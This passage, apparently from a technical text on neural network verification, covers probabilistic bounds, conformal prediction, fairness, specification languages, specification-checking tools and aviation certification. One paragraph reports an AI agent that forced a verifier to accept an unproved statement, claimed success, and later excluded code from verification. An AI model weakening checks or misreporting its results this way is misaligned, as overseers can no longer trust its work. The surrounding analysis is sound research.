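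The result therefore depends heavily on the prior belief and is only as well justified as that belief. The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk and that the car does not change. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because developers keep updating their cars during testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested.

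### Computing a probability instead of sampling

If the inputs follow a known probability distribution, a verifier can bound the failure rate without sampling. Suppose the inputs to the network that computes |x₁ − x₂| are uniformly distributed over the unit square, and the property is y ≤ 0.9. The verifier divides the square into 100 equal smaller squares and uses interval arithmetic on each. This proves the property on 98 of them and leaves two corner squares undecided, so the failure probability is between 0 and 2%.

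Cutting each corner square into four tightens the bounds. One of the four smaller squares satisfies the property, one violates it (except at a single point, which has probability zero), and two remain undecided. The failure probability is now between 0.5% and 1.5%. Further cuts bring both bounds closer to the true value of 1%.

Boetius and colleagues combine this method with the linear bounds used in ordinary neural network verification. They compare it with an exact method and a sampling method on property 2 of ACAS Xu, again with evenly spread inputs. For one of the networks, the results were:

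| Method | Share of inputs that violate property 2 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bounds | 0.17% to 2.92% | 10 seconds |
| Computed bounds | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1 hour |
| Exact calculation, on another computer | 1.43% | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| Sampling, 99.9% confidence | At most 3.61% | 65 seconds |

Boetius and colleagues describe their bounds as absolutely certain, and prefer them to bounds obtained by sampling for high-risk uses. But the certainty depends on the input distribution, and real encounters between aircraft are not spread evenly over the region. Their calculation also ignores rounding errors. Sampling doesn't require a formula for the distribution, as long as the samples come from it. It also works for images, whereas these ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs.

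### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a sampling method that replaces a network's single answer with a range or set that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. Suppose a network estimates distances, and engineers measure its errors on 99 examples that they did not use for training. If the next example comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 measured errors. If that measured error is 3 m, the system can report its estimate plus or minus 3 m. Kapoor and colleagues set a threshold for their robot monitor using the 37th smallest of 40 distances, a rank given by the same calculation.

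*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to networks that find runways in images taken during landing approaches. The network draws a box around the runway, and later steps find the runway's corners inside the box and use them to calculate the aircraft's position. If the box cuts off part of the runway, some corners may be missing, and the calculation becomes unreliable with fewer than three.

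Zouzou and colleagues tested two runway detectors. YOLOv5 scored 96.9% and YOLOv6 scored 98.1% on average precision, a standard measure based on how much the predicted and true boxes overlap. When the predicted box also had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%.

They then enlarged the boxes based on how far the runway extended beyond each side of the predicted box in examples with known answers. They aimed for at least 70% of the enlarged boxes to contain the whole runway. They split the permitted 30% of failures equally among the four sides, so each side could be too short in up to 7.5% of cases. In tests, between 73.9% and 77.1% of the boxes contained the whole runway, depending on the detector and on whether they enlarged the boxes by a fixed number of pixels or by a percentage. The enlarged boxes were on average 1.11 to 1.16 times as large as the originals, measured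 by the square root of the area. The stricter scores rose to between 52.7% and 56.9%.

A target of 70% is far too low for landing an aircraft without other aids. A stricter target needs larger boxes and more examples. With this method, a failure rate of 0.0001 would require 39,999 examples, because each of a box's four sides could fail only once in 40,000 cases. The guarantee also covers only boxes that the researchers could match to a runway, so it doesn't limit how often the detector misses a runway completely.

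### Group fairness

Individual fairness compares the decisions on two similar people, while *group fairness* compares how often people in different groups get a particular decision. Seshia and colleagues give the example of *demographic parity*, which requires the probability of a decision to be the same whatever the value of a sensitive attribute such as sex. Boetius and colleagues verify a looser version:

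P(yes | disadvantaged) / P(yes | advantaged) ≥ 0.8

A verifier can prove this by bounding the two probabilities separately. If the first is between 0.40 and 0.44 and the second between 0.45 and 0.48, the ratio is at least 0.40/0.48, or about 0.83, and the property holds. Boetius and colleagues tested this method on small networks that predict whether an American earns more than $50,000, with an input distribution fitted to census data. Their tool took under 30 minutes with up to seven input variables, but timed out after an hour with eight, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values.

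Another reasonable definition, *equalised odds*, depends on whether applicants would repay a loan. Applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must applicants who would not. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay and 30 of 100 in group B, and that a bank can predict perfectly who would. The table compares two rules the bank could use. Rule 1 approves everyone who would repay, and rule 2 approves the 45 best applicants from each group.

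| Rule and group | Approved | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, group A | 60 of 100 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Rule 1, group B | 30 of 100 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 |
| Rule 2, group A | 45 of 100 | 45 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Rule 2, group B | 45 of 100 | 30 of 30 | 15 of 70 |

Rule 1 satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity, since its approval ratio is only 0.5. Rule 2 satisfies demographic parity but not equalised odds, because it refuses 15 people in group A who would repay and none in group B.

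A better rule can't fully remove the conflict. Let t be the chance of approval for people who would repay and f the chance for the others. Equalised odds requires t to be the same in both groups, and f as well, so the approval rates are 0.6t + 0.4f in group A and 0.3t + 0.7f in group B. These rates are equal only if t = f, meaning the bank ignores whether people will repay. With the looser threshold of 0.8, the bank can satisfy both definitions only if f is at least 47% of t.

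*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a related result about three requirements for scores that estimate a probability. The first is that a score mean the same in both groups, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 repay in each group. The second is that people who repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't repay do too. All three can hold together only if the scores predict perfectly or both groups repay at the same rate.

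A verifier can check any of these definitions, but people have to choose which one to use. Equalised odds is also hard to apply in lending, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### When the average hides the danger

A limit on the failure rate doesn't restrict where the failures occur. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and four misses in a row lead to a collision. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector fails on four given pictures in a row is one in 100 million. The average miss rate is also 1% if 1% of scenes are foggy and the detector misses everyone in fog and nobody elsewhere, but then every encounter in fog ends in a collision.

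Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found a real example of such a cluster. They tested a YOLOv12 detector on road images and counted how many of the people in them it found:

| Conditions | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 23% |

The sample has only 22 people, but a detector with an independent 65% chance of finding each person would find five or fewer less than once in 10,000 tests. People in the same picture are not independent, so the real evidence is somewhat weaker. The problem is not visible in the overall figure, which would have fallen only from 65.32% to 65.30% if the detector had missed all 22.

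Herd and colleagues propose a separate estimate for each situation, with a measure of its uncertainty. Engineers can then collect more data in fog or keep the system from operating in it. But each extra condition leaves fewer examples per situation. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method also depends on identifying the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic.

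Even a correct guarantee can stop holding when the inputs change, and if the guaranteed failure rate is very low, a small change can be enough. Suppose a component fails on 0.01% of its usual inputs. If one input in a thousand is then of a new kind on which it always fails, the failure rate rises to about 0.11%, eleven times the original figure. Zouzou and colleagues note that the guarantee for their runway boxes requires the calibration data to match the conditions of use.

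A failure rate of one in 10,000 gives little protection against an attacker who can change the inputs, because the attacker can search for one that causes a failure and use it repeatedly. A proof that covers every input in a region doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs.

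## Writing properties in a formal language and checking that they match the intent

A verifier can check a property only if it is written in a language that the tool can process. The language may be unable to express the property, and the person or program translating the requirement may write a different property from the one people wanted.

### One property in two languages

The small braking network has two inputs, the speed divided by 40 and the distance divided by 200. A positive output means "brake". Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 30 m away, and the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 1 m. The robustness property is that the output is positive for every distance reading from 29 to 31 m.

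Most tools accept such properties in VNN-LIB, the language that the VNN-COMP competition uses. In version 1.0, apart from the lines that declare the variables, the property looks like this:

```
(assert (<= 0.5 X_0))
(assert (<= X_0 0.5))
(assert (<= 0.145 X_1))
(assert (<= X_1 0.155))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

X stands for inputs and Y for outputs. The first two lines fix the speed, the next two limit the distance, and the last describes a violation, a failure to brake. As before, "unsat" means the property holds.

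The language Vehicle expresses the same property in metres:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [1]

normalise : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [2]
normalise x = [x ! 0 / 40, x ! 1 / 200]

@property
brakesDespiteError : Bool
brakesDespiteError = forall distance .
  29 <= distance <= 31 =>
    controller (normalise [20, distance]) ! 0 > 0
```

"Rat" means rational number, and "x ! 0" is the first element of x. Because the conversion is part of the specification, Vehicle can calculate the scaled limits itself, which addresses the embedding gap. According to *Vehicle* (2024), engineers can also use the same specification to train the network. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, states its properties in clinical units. It supplies facts about the patient when it compiles the specification, so the specification's text stays the same for every patient.

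CAISAR, the platform developed by Alberti and colleagues, extends a language for verifying conventional programs. A CAISAR specification can load a file of examples and require robustness around each one, pass one network's output to another, or compare two networks. VNN-LIB 1.0 can't express any of this directly. It covers linear conditions on the inputs and outputs of a single network, and its files grow with the number of inputs. A robustness property for a 784-pixel image needs 1,568 limits on the inputs.

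Existing verifiers can't process many of CAISAR's properties, so CAISAR edits the networks. To compare two networks, for example, it can build a larger one that contains both and subtracts their outputs. An ordinary verifier then only has to check that the difference stays within limits. CAISAR can pass properties to nine verification tools this way without modifying the tools.

Vehicle and CAISAR both treat a network as a function from inputs to outputs, so their properties can't refer to internal components such as a ReLU. Neither language makes concepts such as "pedestrian" easier to define. *Vehicle* (2022) acknowledges that its specifications use rational numbers, although networks use floating-point numbers.

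### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four faults in version 1.0. That version has no formal grammar, so tools accept incompatible variants. It allows only one network with one input array and one output array. It doesn't specify what kind of numbers the tool should use, and it doesn't define exactly what a query means.

Version 2.0 queries begin by declaring networks. Suppose engineers want to prove that the braking network's output never falls when the obstacle is closer and the speed is the same. This property compares two runs, so the query declares the network twice. Without the version line and the limits on the inputs, it is:

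```
(declare-network near
  (declare-input Xn float32 [2])
  (declare-output Yn float32 [1]))
(declare-network far
  (equal-to near)
  (declare-input Xf float32 [2])
  (declare-output Yf float32 [1]))

(assert (== Xn[0] Xf[0]))
(assert (<= Xn[1] Xf[1]))
(assert (< Yn[0] Yf[0]))
```

The line with "equal-to" makes the second network a copy of the first, so a tool can calculate bounds for one and reuse them for the other. Users of version 1.0 had to merge the copies into a single file, which prevents this reuse. Merging also means the verified file isn't the one that runs, a drawback that CAISAR's edited networks share. Another keyword, "isomorphic-to", declares networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

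A query can also name a hidden layer's output and set conditions on it. Such conditions can express properties like the activation patterns Geng and colleagues used for the digit 1, which require some ReLUs to be on and others off.

Version 2.0 gives every variable a numeric type, such as "float32" for 32-bit floating-point numbers. A query that compares a 16-bit number with a 32-bit one is invalid. Many verifiers calculate with unlimited precision, so version 2.0 also includes the type "real". A query's author who uses "real" accepts that rounding may make the verdict wrong for the network as it actually runs, and the query records the assumption of unlimited precision.

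The answer to a query is yes if some values of the declared inputs make all the assertions true, and no otherwise. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole definition in the theorem prover Agda to check that it is consistent. However, the answer depends on which function each network computes, and the network is in a separate file in the ONNX format, which has no formal definition. A working group began formally defining part of the format in 2024, but has not announced a release date.

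Roy and colleagues therefore separate the two problems with a *network theory*, a list of what a model format must supply before a query has a definite meaning. This includes:

- the numeric types and the values they represent
- the mathematical function behind each output of a network, including the outputs of its hidden layers
- the arithmetic and comparison operations
- a rule for deciding whether two networks have the same structure

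VNN-LIB's definition works for any format that supplies these. When ONNX changes, someone has to update the network theory but not the language. A verdict that no such input exists therefore assumes the network theory.

A query in version 2.0 can look for inputs that violate a condition, but it still can't combine "for every" with "there is". For example, no single query can express "for every speed, there is a distance at which the car doesn't brake", a property that would rule out a network that always brakes. The variables also still stand for the network's own scaled numbers, so tools such as Vehicle remain useful for generating queries. The developers of several leading verifiers have committed to supporting the new version.

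### Specifications that permit too much or too little

A formula can have an exact meaning and still fail to express what was intended. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple programming task. The program must return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Positions count from 0, so the right answer for 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 is 1.

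One specification requires the answer to be either −1 or the last such position, which is too permissive because it allows −1 for the list above. Another requires the answer to be the last such position, which is too strict because it forbids the correct answer of −1 for 1, 2, 3. Dai and colleagues call a specification *sound* if it permits only wanted behaviour and *complete* if it permits all wanted behaviour. These words mean something different when they describe a verifier.

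People usually notice an overly strict postcondition, such as property 2 of ACAS Xu, because acceptable programs fail to satisfy it. No such failure reveals a postcondition that is too permissive or a precondition that is too narrow, since narrowing a precondition only removes cases from the proof.

No tool can compare a formula directly with an intent, because a solver needs two formal objects and the intent isn't one. Somebody could write the intent as a second formula and use a solver to check whether the two are equivalent, but the second formula could also be wrong. Confirming that a formula is well formed doesn't help much, since a well-formed formula can express the wrong condition. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, points out that although no procedure can prove that a formula means what a requirement means, a single concrete case can show that it doesn't. Most indirect checks are searches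 for such a case.

### Contradictions and empty proofs

The Formal Context Protocol (FCP) is a set of checks for programs and other material that AI systems produce. In one of Shashank's examples, a shop wants a function that calculates the charge for an order. One rule makes shipping, which otherwise costs $4.99, free for orders of $50 or more. Another forbids the charge from falling when the customer adds items. No program can follow both rules, because under the first, raising an order from $49.99 to $50.00 lowers the charge from $54.98 to $50.00.

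To find such contradictions, FCP searches for inputs where no possible output satisfies every rule. It concentrates on values next to the numbers in the requirements. It found this pair of orders in 17 to 65 seconds, before anyone had written a program. A simpler consistency check missed the contradiction because it didn't try any order at the $50 threshold.

*Vacuity* is a related problem, in which a property holds only because the situation it describes never occurs. In Shashank's hardware study, a language model formalising the requirements for a data queue assumed that no one adds data when the queue is full. This is a reasonable demand on whoever uses the queue, but assuming it made two of the model's properties vacuous.

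Engineers can check for vacuity as they would for an environment model without obstacles, by using the verifier to try to prove that the situation never occurs. A failed proof doesn't rule out vacuity, because the verifier may have missed a proof that exists.

### Concrete examples

People can also test a specification by listing outputs it should accept and outputs it should reject. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed the main weakness of this check by constructing a specification that got a perfect score. Its postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition accepted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle, so a proof would have covered nothing useful. The examples should therefore also include inputs that the precondition must accept. Even then, the check shows only how the specification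 treats those examples.

### Altered programs that still verify

Another test is to change the program and check whether it still satisfies the specification. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) automated this test for small Dafny programs. They call a specification *strong* if it permits exactly one output for each allowed input, and *weak* if it permits more than one output for some input. A specification is *vacuous* if no input meets its precondition, and *infeasible* if some allowed input has no permitted output.

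DafnyCert first tries to prove that the specification is strong. It calls the program twice on the same input and tries to prove, from the specification alone, that the two results are equal. If this fails, it makes many small changes to the program, keeps the altered versions that still verify, and searches for an input on which one of them gives a different result from the original. Either outcome produces a certificate that others can check with Dafny.

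One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. DafnyCert replaced it with a program that always returns 0, which also passed verification.

Silva and colleagues applied the method to 3,910 programs from two existing collections. DafnyCert produced certificates for 91% of them automatically, and the researchers completed the rest by other means. They found that 3,323 specifications were weak and 587 were strong. The labels in one collection came from a language model's output, and 252 of the 359 specifications (70%) labelled strong in its single-program files were weak. Human annotators labelled the other collection, in which 19 of the 218 specifications were labelled strong but were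 weak.

Simply replacing the whole program with one that returns default values exposed 69% of a sample of 431 weak specifications.

A strong specification can require the wrong behaviour, such as sorting numbers in decreasing order when people want increasing order. A weak one may be exactly what people want, as with the personnel records sorted only by surname. But if a task has only one right answer, a weak specification is incomplete.

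Silva and colleagues also describe a case from a larger system, the verified distributed system IronFleet. Its program carried out each request only once, even if it received the request again, but the specification didn't require this. When another research group removed the protection against repeated requests, the altered program still passed the verifier.

### Translation back into plain language

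The tool claimcheck, by Amster and colleagues, uses two language models. The first receives the formal specification but not the requirement, and describes in English what the specification guarantees. The second compares this description with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The first model described the result as containing every element except the last, and the second model flagged the mismatch.

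The first model doesn't receive the requirement because a model that has just seen "remove the front element" tends to read that meaning into the formula. When Amster and colleagues included the requirement, the share of faulty specifications that the tool detected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

They tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement, in Dafny and three languages for mathematical proofs. About a third of the statements were correct ones that the researchers had rewritten without changing their meaning, so a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score is the average of two percentages, the share of correct statements accepted and the share of faulty ones detected:

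| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares the requirement and the formula | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical faults | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| claimcheck | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

Most of the improvement over the second method came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck detected fewer of the faulty statements, 88.4% compared with 95.9%. This is a serious drawback if missing a fault is much worse than doing an unnecessary review.

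The advantage may also shrink as models improve. With a stronger model as the judge, a variant of claimcheck scored within one point of the second method. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study of Lean statements in which translating back into English did worse than direct comparison. They tested only single contracts and theorem statements, which are short enough to read at once.

### Comparing separate readings

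If several models formalise a requirement in the same way, this is some evidence that the formalisation is correct, but models often make the same mistake. When Dai and colleagues asked a model 30 times to formalise the task about positions in a list, five of the results were correct and eight had the same fault of allowing −1 for every list. A vote would therefore have chosen the wrong specification.

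One remedy is to create two artificial languages for each task. Both can express the right specification, but it must be structured differently in each, so a model can't simply repeat the same formula. The tool accepts a specification only if a solver proves that the versions in the two languages are equivalent. On two collections of programming tasks, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct, as judged by tests, by 12.0% and 42.9% over the best alternative.

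FCP also has two language models formalise each requirement without access to the program or to each other's work, then uses a solver to look for a case that one formalisation permits and the other forbids. In a study of four hardware designs, 44 of 98 formalisations matched the intended meaning. Trusting the models' properties as written would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements (23%), while FCP certified none. All 45 disagreements between formalisations involved a real error, but two of the 11 agreements were wrong.

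This safety requires a lot of human review. On correct reference designs, FCP accepted only 31 of 104 readings without sending them to a person.

Shashank also gave three models ten programming tasks, each with a deliberate contradiction in its requirements. All 30 resulting programs passed the tests written by the models that produced them, although each program violated at least one requirement. FCP certified three of the 33 violations, all on a task about gift cards with a limit of $500. Loading $100 or more earned a $5 bonus, and the requirements didn't make clear whether the bonus counted towards the limit. Both formalising models and all three programming models assumed that it did, contrary to the official answer. Adding a deliberately opposite reading removed the three false certificates.

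The official answers and the contradictions were Shashank's own, and all the models belonged to the Claude family. Results were less favourable in a test on programming problems that other researchers had made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. FCP asked a question backed by a solver on 34 of the 53 altered problems it managed to review. The same model, when simply told to ask questions before programming, asked them on about 56 of 60. FCP's advantage in this test was that it could support its questions with evidence.

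### A proof that omitted the encoding

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to write and verify security software. One of the programs implements FrodoKEM, a method for establishing shared encryption keys, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. When encoding a message as a series of numbers, the agent's code always put two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM.

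The verifier had correctly proved that the program never overflows, reads outside an array or uses a value before setting it. The program also passed the official tests for the smallest version. The fault showed up only in the official tests for the larger versions, which list the exact outputs for given inputs. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. More exactly, the specification was too permissive because it omitted the encoding that the standard requires.

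The agent made a similar error with SSH, a protocol for secure connections, when it put two values in the wrong order while calculating encryption keys. Every proof succeeded and the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The official tests and OpenSSH were useful because neither depended on the agent's understanding of the standard.

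### Which checks carry over to learned components

This evidence comes from conventional programs, hardware designs and mathematical statements, so it doesn't show how often the checks would find faults in specifications for neural networks, though several of the checks clearly apply to such specifications.

Robustness requirements can contradict each other. For example, the small classifier can't label 0.4 and 0.7 correctly and also be robust at both with ε = 0.2, because the input 0.55 is within 0.2 of both and would need two labels. A program can search the training data for such pairs before engineers train a network.

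The vacuity check is also easy. Deleting the last line of the VNN-LIB 1.0 query above leaves only the precondition, and the tool should then return "sat". If someone had swapped the limits 0.145 and 0.155, no input would meet the precondition, and the original query would return "unsat" for every network, which is also the result when the property is proved.

Concrete examples can test a precondition when the inputs have a clear meaning. One example with a heading of −3.13 would have revealed the gap in property 3 of ACAS Xu. For photographs, people still have to supply the expected answers.

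DafnyCert's test for a single permitted output is less useful for properties such as robustness, monotonicity and fairness, which all allow many outputs. A specification made of such properties is nearly always weak, but engineers can still check whether a trivial replacement for the network satisfies it. For example, a network that always outputs 1 brakes at every distance and satisfies the robustness property, so the specification needs another property about when not to brake.

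The specification language determines whether translation back into English works. A reader of the VNN-LIB query can report only that the second input lies between 0.145 and 0.155. A reader of the Vehicle version can report a distance of 29 to 31 m and compare it with the requirement. Neither text shows whether the engineers divided distances by 200 when they trained the network, so they have to check the conversion separately.

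One check in FCP, designed for systems with a learned component, lets that component produce any output. Shashank applied it to an online shop's returns assistant, in which a language model proposes each action and a conventional program decides whether to carry it out. When a 91-line program checked the proposals, eight of the nine rules held whatever the model proposed, and the ninth was part of a contradiction in the requirements. When the program carried out every proposal, all the rules depended on the model's behaviour, and the solver's first counterexample was a $406 refund in the first turn. An emergency braking system would fail the same check, which is why its detector needs a contract.

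### Specifications written by language models

Language models can reduce the labour of formal verification. Philipp supervised the FrodoKEM work for about six hours, whereas a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. Philipp's time was shorter by a factor of about 40, or about 20 counting the time spent reviewing and preparing instructions for the agent. Philipp calls this single comparison only illustrative.

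The quality of generated specifications is less impressive. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 wrote contracts for short Python programs. Of the contracts that accepted the correct program, only 39.5% also rejected every faulty version.

An agent may also weaken the check instead of fixing the program. In Philipp's project, an agent that couldn't complete a proof used a command that makes the verifier accept a statement without proof, and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded many parts of the program from verification. Some exclusions are necessary, such as those for code that communicates over a network, so an automatic ban would not have worked. A person therefore has to review the assumptions and exclusions as well as the required properties.

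*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) suggests that people approve a *Verification Contract* before an agent writes any code. For each requirement, the contract lists claims that could turn out to be false, the evidence needed for each claim, and any open questions. For a document service, a requirement might be that users can read only their own documents, and an open question might be whether administrators can read everything. A language model can draft the contract. The contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks, not on the amount of code, so people may be able to review it even when they can't review the program.

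Sion and April's experiment supports only part of this proposal. Tests by a model that started without seeing the programmer model's conversation found more of the 46 deliberately inserted faults than the programmer model's own tests did. Using a model from a different company brought no further improvement. But the testing models worked directly from the specifications, so the experiment did not test whether the contracts help people notice mistakes.

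For the braking network, a person would have to approve the range of speeds and distances, the sensor error of 1 m, the conversion to the network's numbers, and the conditions under which the car must not brake. Much of this requires knowledge of cars and sensors but not of logic. People who don't know logic can also answer some questions about ambiguous requirements. For the shop's checkout function, FCP reduced the open issues to three: which rule takes precedence at $50, whether the $50 applies before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent. The shop has to answer each question only once, because the answers apply to every program written for the same requirements. Such a list can still be incomplete, because it contains only the ambiguities that a model or the solver found.

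## Formal properties in the approval of aircraft software

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince an aviation authority that its software is safe. For conventional software, the evidence can already include proofs. *ED-216* (2012), from the European aviation standards organisation EUROCAE, is a supplement to the European guidelines for avionics software. It describes how the required activities and evidence change when engineers use formal methods.

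Learned components don't fit the existing guidelines well. Developers of conventional avionics trace their code back to requirements and measure how much of it their tests run. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains why neither check works for a neural network. No single weight or layer represents a design choice that engineers could trace to a requirement. Tests reach 100% coverage too easily, because a network does nearly the same additions and multiplications for every input.

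Cofer, who works for the avionics company Collins Aerospace, sees the main problem as showing that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. The slides divide this into three topics, whose names differ from those in verification research:

- *Generalisation* concerns inputs that lie between the training examples.
- *Stability* concerns small changes around the training examples, so it corresponds to local robustness.
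- *Robustness* concerns inputs near the edge of the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the component is supposed to work.

### A network that predicts when a bearing will wear out

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). The report examines a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Ground maintenance staff use the estimate to replace bearings when needed rather than on a fixed schedule. If the estimate is too high, a worn bearing may stay in service.

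The network receives sensor measurements from several successive moments and returns one number. Collins has also entered three versions of such a network in the VNN-COMP competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, the versions differ in input size and number of filters, and all use ReLUs.

Nobody can write a formula for a bearing's true remaining life, so the engineers specified how a sensible estimate should behave. For a window of measurements x and an estimate f(x), the competition's three kinds of property can be written as follows:

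- *Stability:* |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε when some measurements change by up to δ. The competition uses values of δ from 5% to 40% and varies between 2 and 16 measurements.
- *Monotonicity:* if a measurement that indicates wear rises, the estimate must not rise, so x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x′) ≤ f(x). The competition uses shifts of 5% to 20%.
- *If-then:* if the measurements lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range, so l ≤ x ≤ u ⇒ a ≤ f(x) ≤ b.

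Suppose the estimate for a bearing is 200 hours and ε is 20 hours. If stronger vibration raises the estimate to 205 hours, the network violates monotonicity but not stability. A network that always outputs 200 hours satisfies both properties. An if-then property can exclude such a network, for example by requiring an estimate below 50 hours whenever vibration is high throughout the window.

In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) call stability and monotonicity non-functional requirements. Neither determines the correct estimate for any bearing, so engineers still have to measure accuracy on bearings whose history they know.

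### From all inputs to the test examples

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) consider an estimator that must be stable for every bearing it is used on. They replace this global property with local ones, defined around the points of the test dataset, and encode these as linear constraints, which ordinary neural network verifiers can process.

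Regions around known examples can miss almost all new inputs, as they did with the handwritten digits. Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to test this reduction more thoroughly and calculate how good an approximation it is. Until then, concluding from the proofs that the requirement is met depends on judging that the test data are representative.

Their method combines abstract interpretation, of which bound propagation is one form, with a search for counterexamples by simulation.

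EASA's summary describes the project as concrete evidence that formal methods, supported by statistics, can help verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It doesn't say how many properties the tools proved or refuted. The main challenge it lists is the size of the networks that the tools can handle.

In another Collins study, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. According to Cofer's slides, the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that is flying in the same direction and is less than 2,750 m away, but the analysis also found that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A regulator can understand both results without knowing how the network works, because they concern only headings and distances.

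### What EASA asks applicants to show

EASA chose the project to address its objectives on the stability of the trained model and of the learning algorithm. A learning algorithm is stable if slightly different training data lead to a similar network. A network verifier analyses one trained network, so it can address the stability of the trained model more directly than that of the learning algorithm.

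These objectives come from EASA's *Concept Paper*, which gives guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA does not fix a value for δ or ε. Applicants choose their own measures of stability and robustness, define acceptable levels and document them. The changes they consider for stability should be representative of the operational design domain. So a proof for δ = 5% is not enough if a bearing's sensors can be wrong by 10%.

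EASA also asks for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on the difference between a network's error rate on its training data and its error rate in use. One classical bound from statistical learning theory is

gap < √((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/η)) / n)

where n is the number of training examples, η is the permitted probability that the bound fails, and d measures how flexible the type of network is. Suppose d is 10,000, which is modest for a neural network, and η is 5%. With 100,000 examples, the formula allows a gap of 55 percentage points. A limit of one percentage point would require about 1.2 billion examples.

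EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the training set is unreasonably large. As an alternative, it suggests deriving a bound from a large separate test set. Applicants would then meet this objective by sampling, even if a verifier had proved the network's stability.

The guidance on data also depends on expert judgment. One suggested check divides the range of each operating parameter into intervals and counts the examples in every combination of intervals. Five parameters with ten intervals each give 100,000 combinations. EASA expects that experts will in most cases need to do extensive work to judge whether a dataset is complete, and points out that nobody can list all the possible backgrounds of an image.

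EASA doesn't currently accept systems that keep learning during operation, which avoids verdicts that apply only to an earlier version of the network. A draft of the third issue of EASA's guidance was open for comment by June 2026, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI* (2026).

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering a more general approach, the *Overarching Properties*, for software that the existing guidelines can't cover. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a learned component. The FAA sponsored the work, but it is not FAA policy.

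A product is considered safe if it has all three properties:

| Property | What it requires | In the terms used for formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour is a correct and complete account of the desired behaviour | The specification matches the intent |
| Correctness | The implementation does what the defined behaviour requires, under foreseeable operating conditions | The entity conforms to the specification, given the basis |
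| Innocuity | Anything in the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable impact | Whatever the entity does beyond its specification is harmless |

The sorting program that always returned an empty list satisfied correctness, but its specification did not satisfy intent. A program that sorts the list properly but also deletes the user's files does not satisfy innocuity, even if the specification never mentions files.

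A neural network verifier's result is evidence for correctness. It contributes to innocuity only if someone has first specified the harmful behaviour as a formal property. The foreseeable operating conditions are part of the basis for judging all three properties, and Paul and colleagues require engineers to use the same assumptions for each.

### A runway system whose failure could be catastrophic

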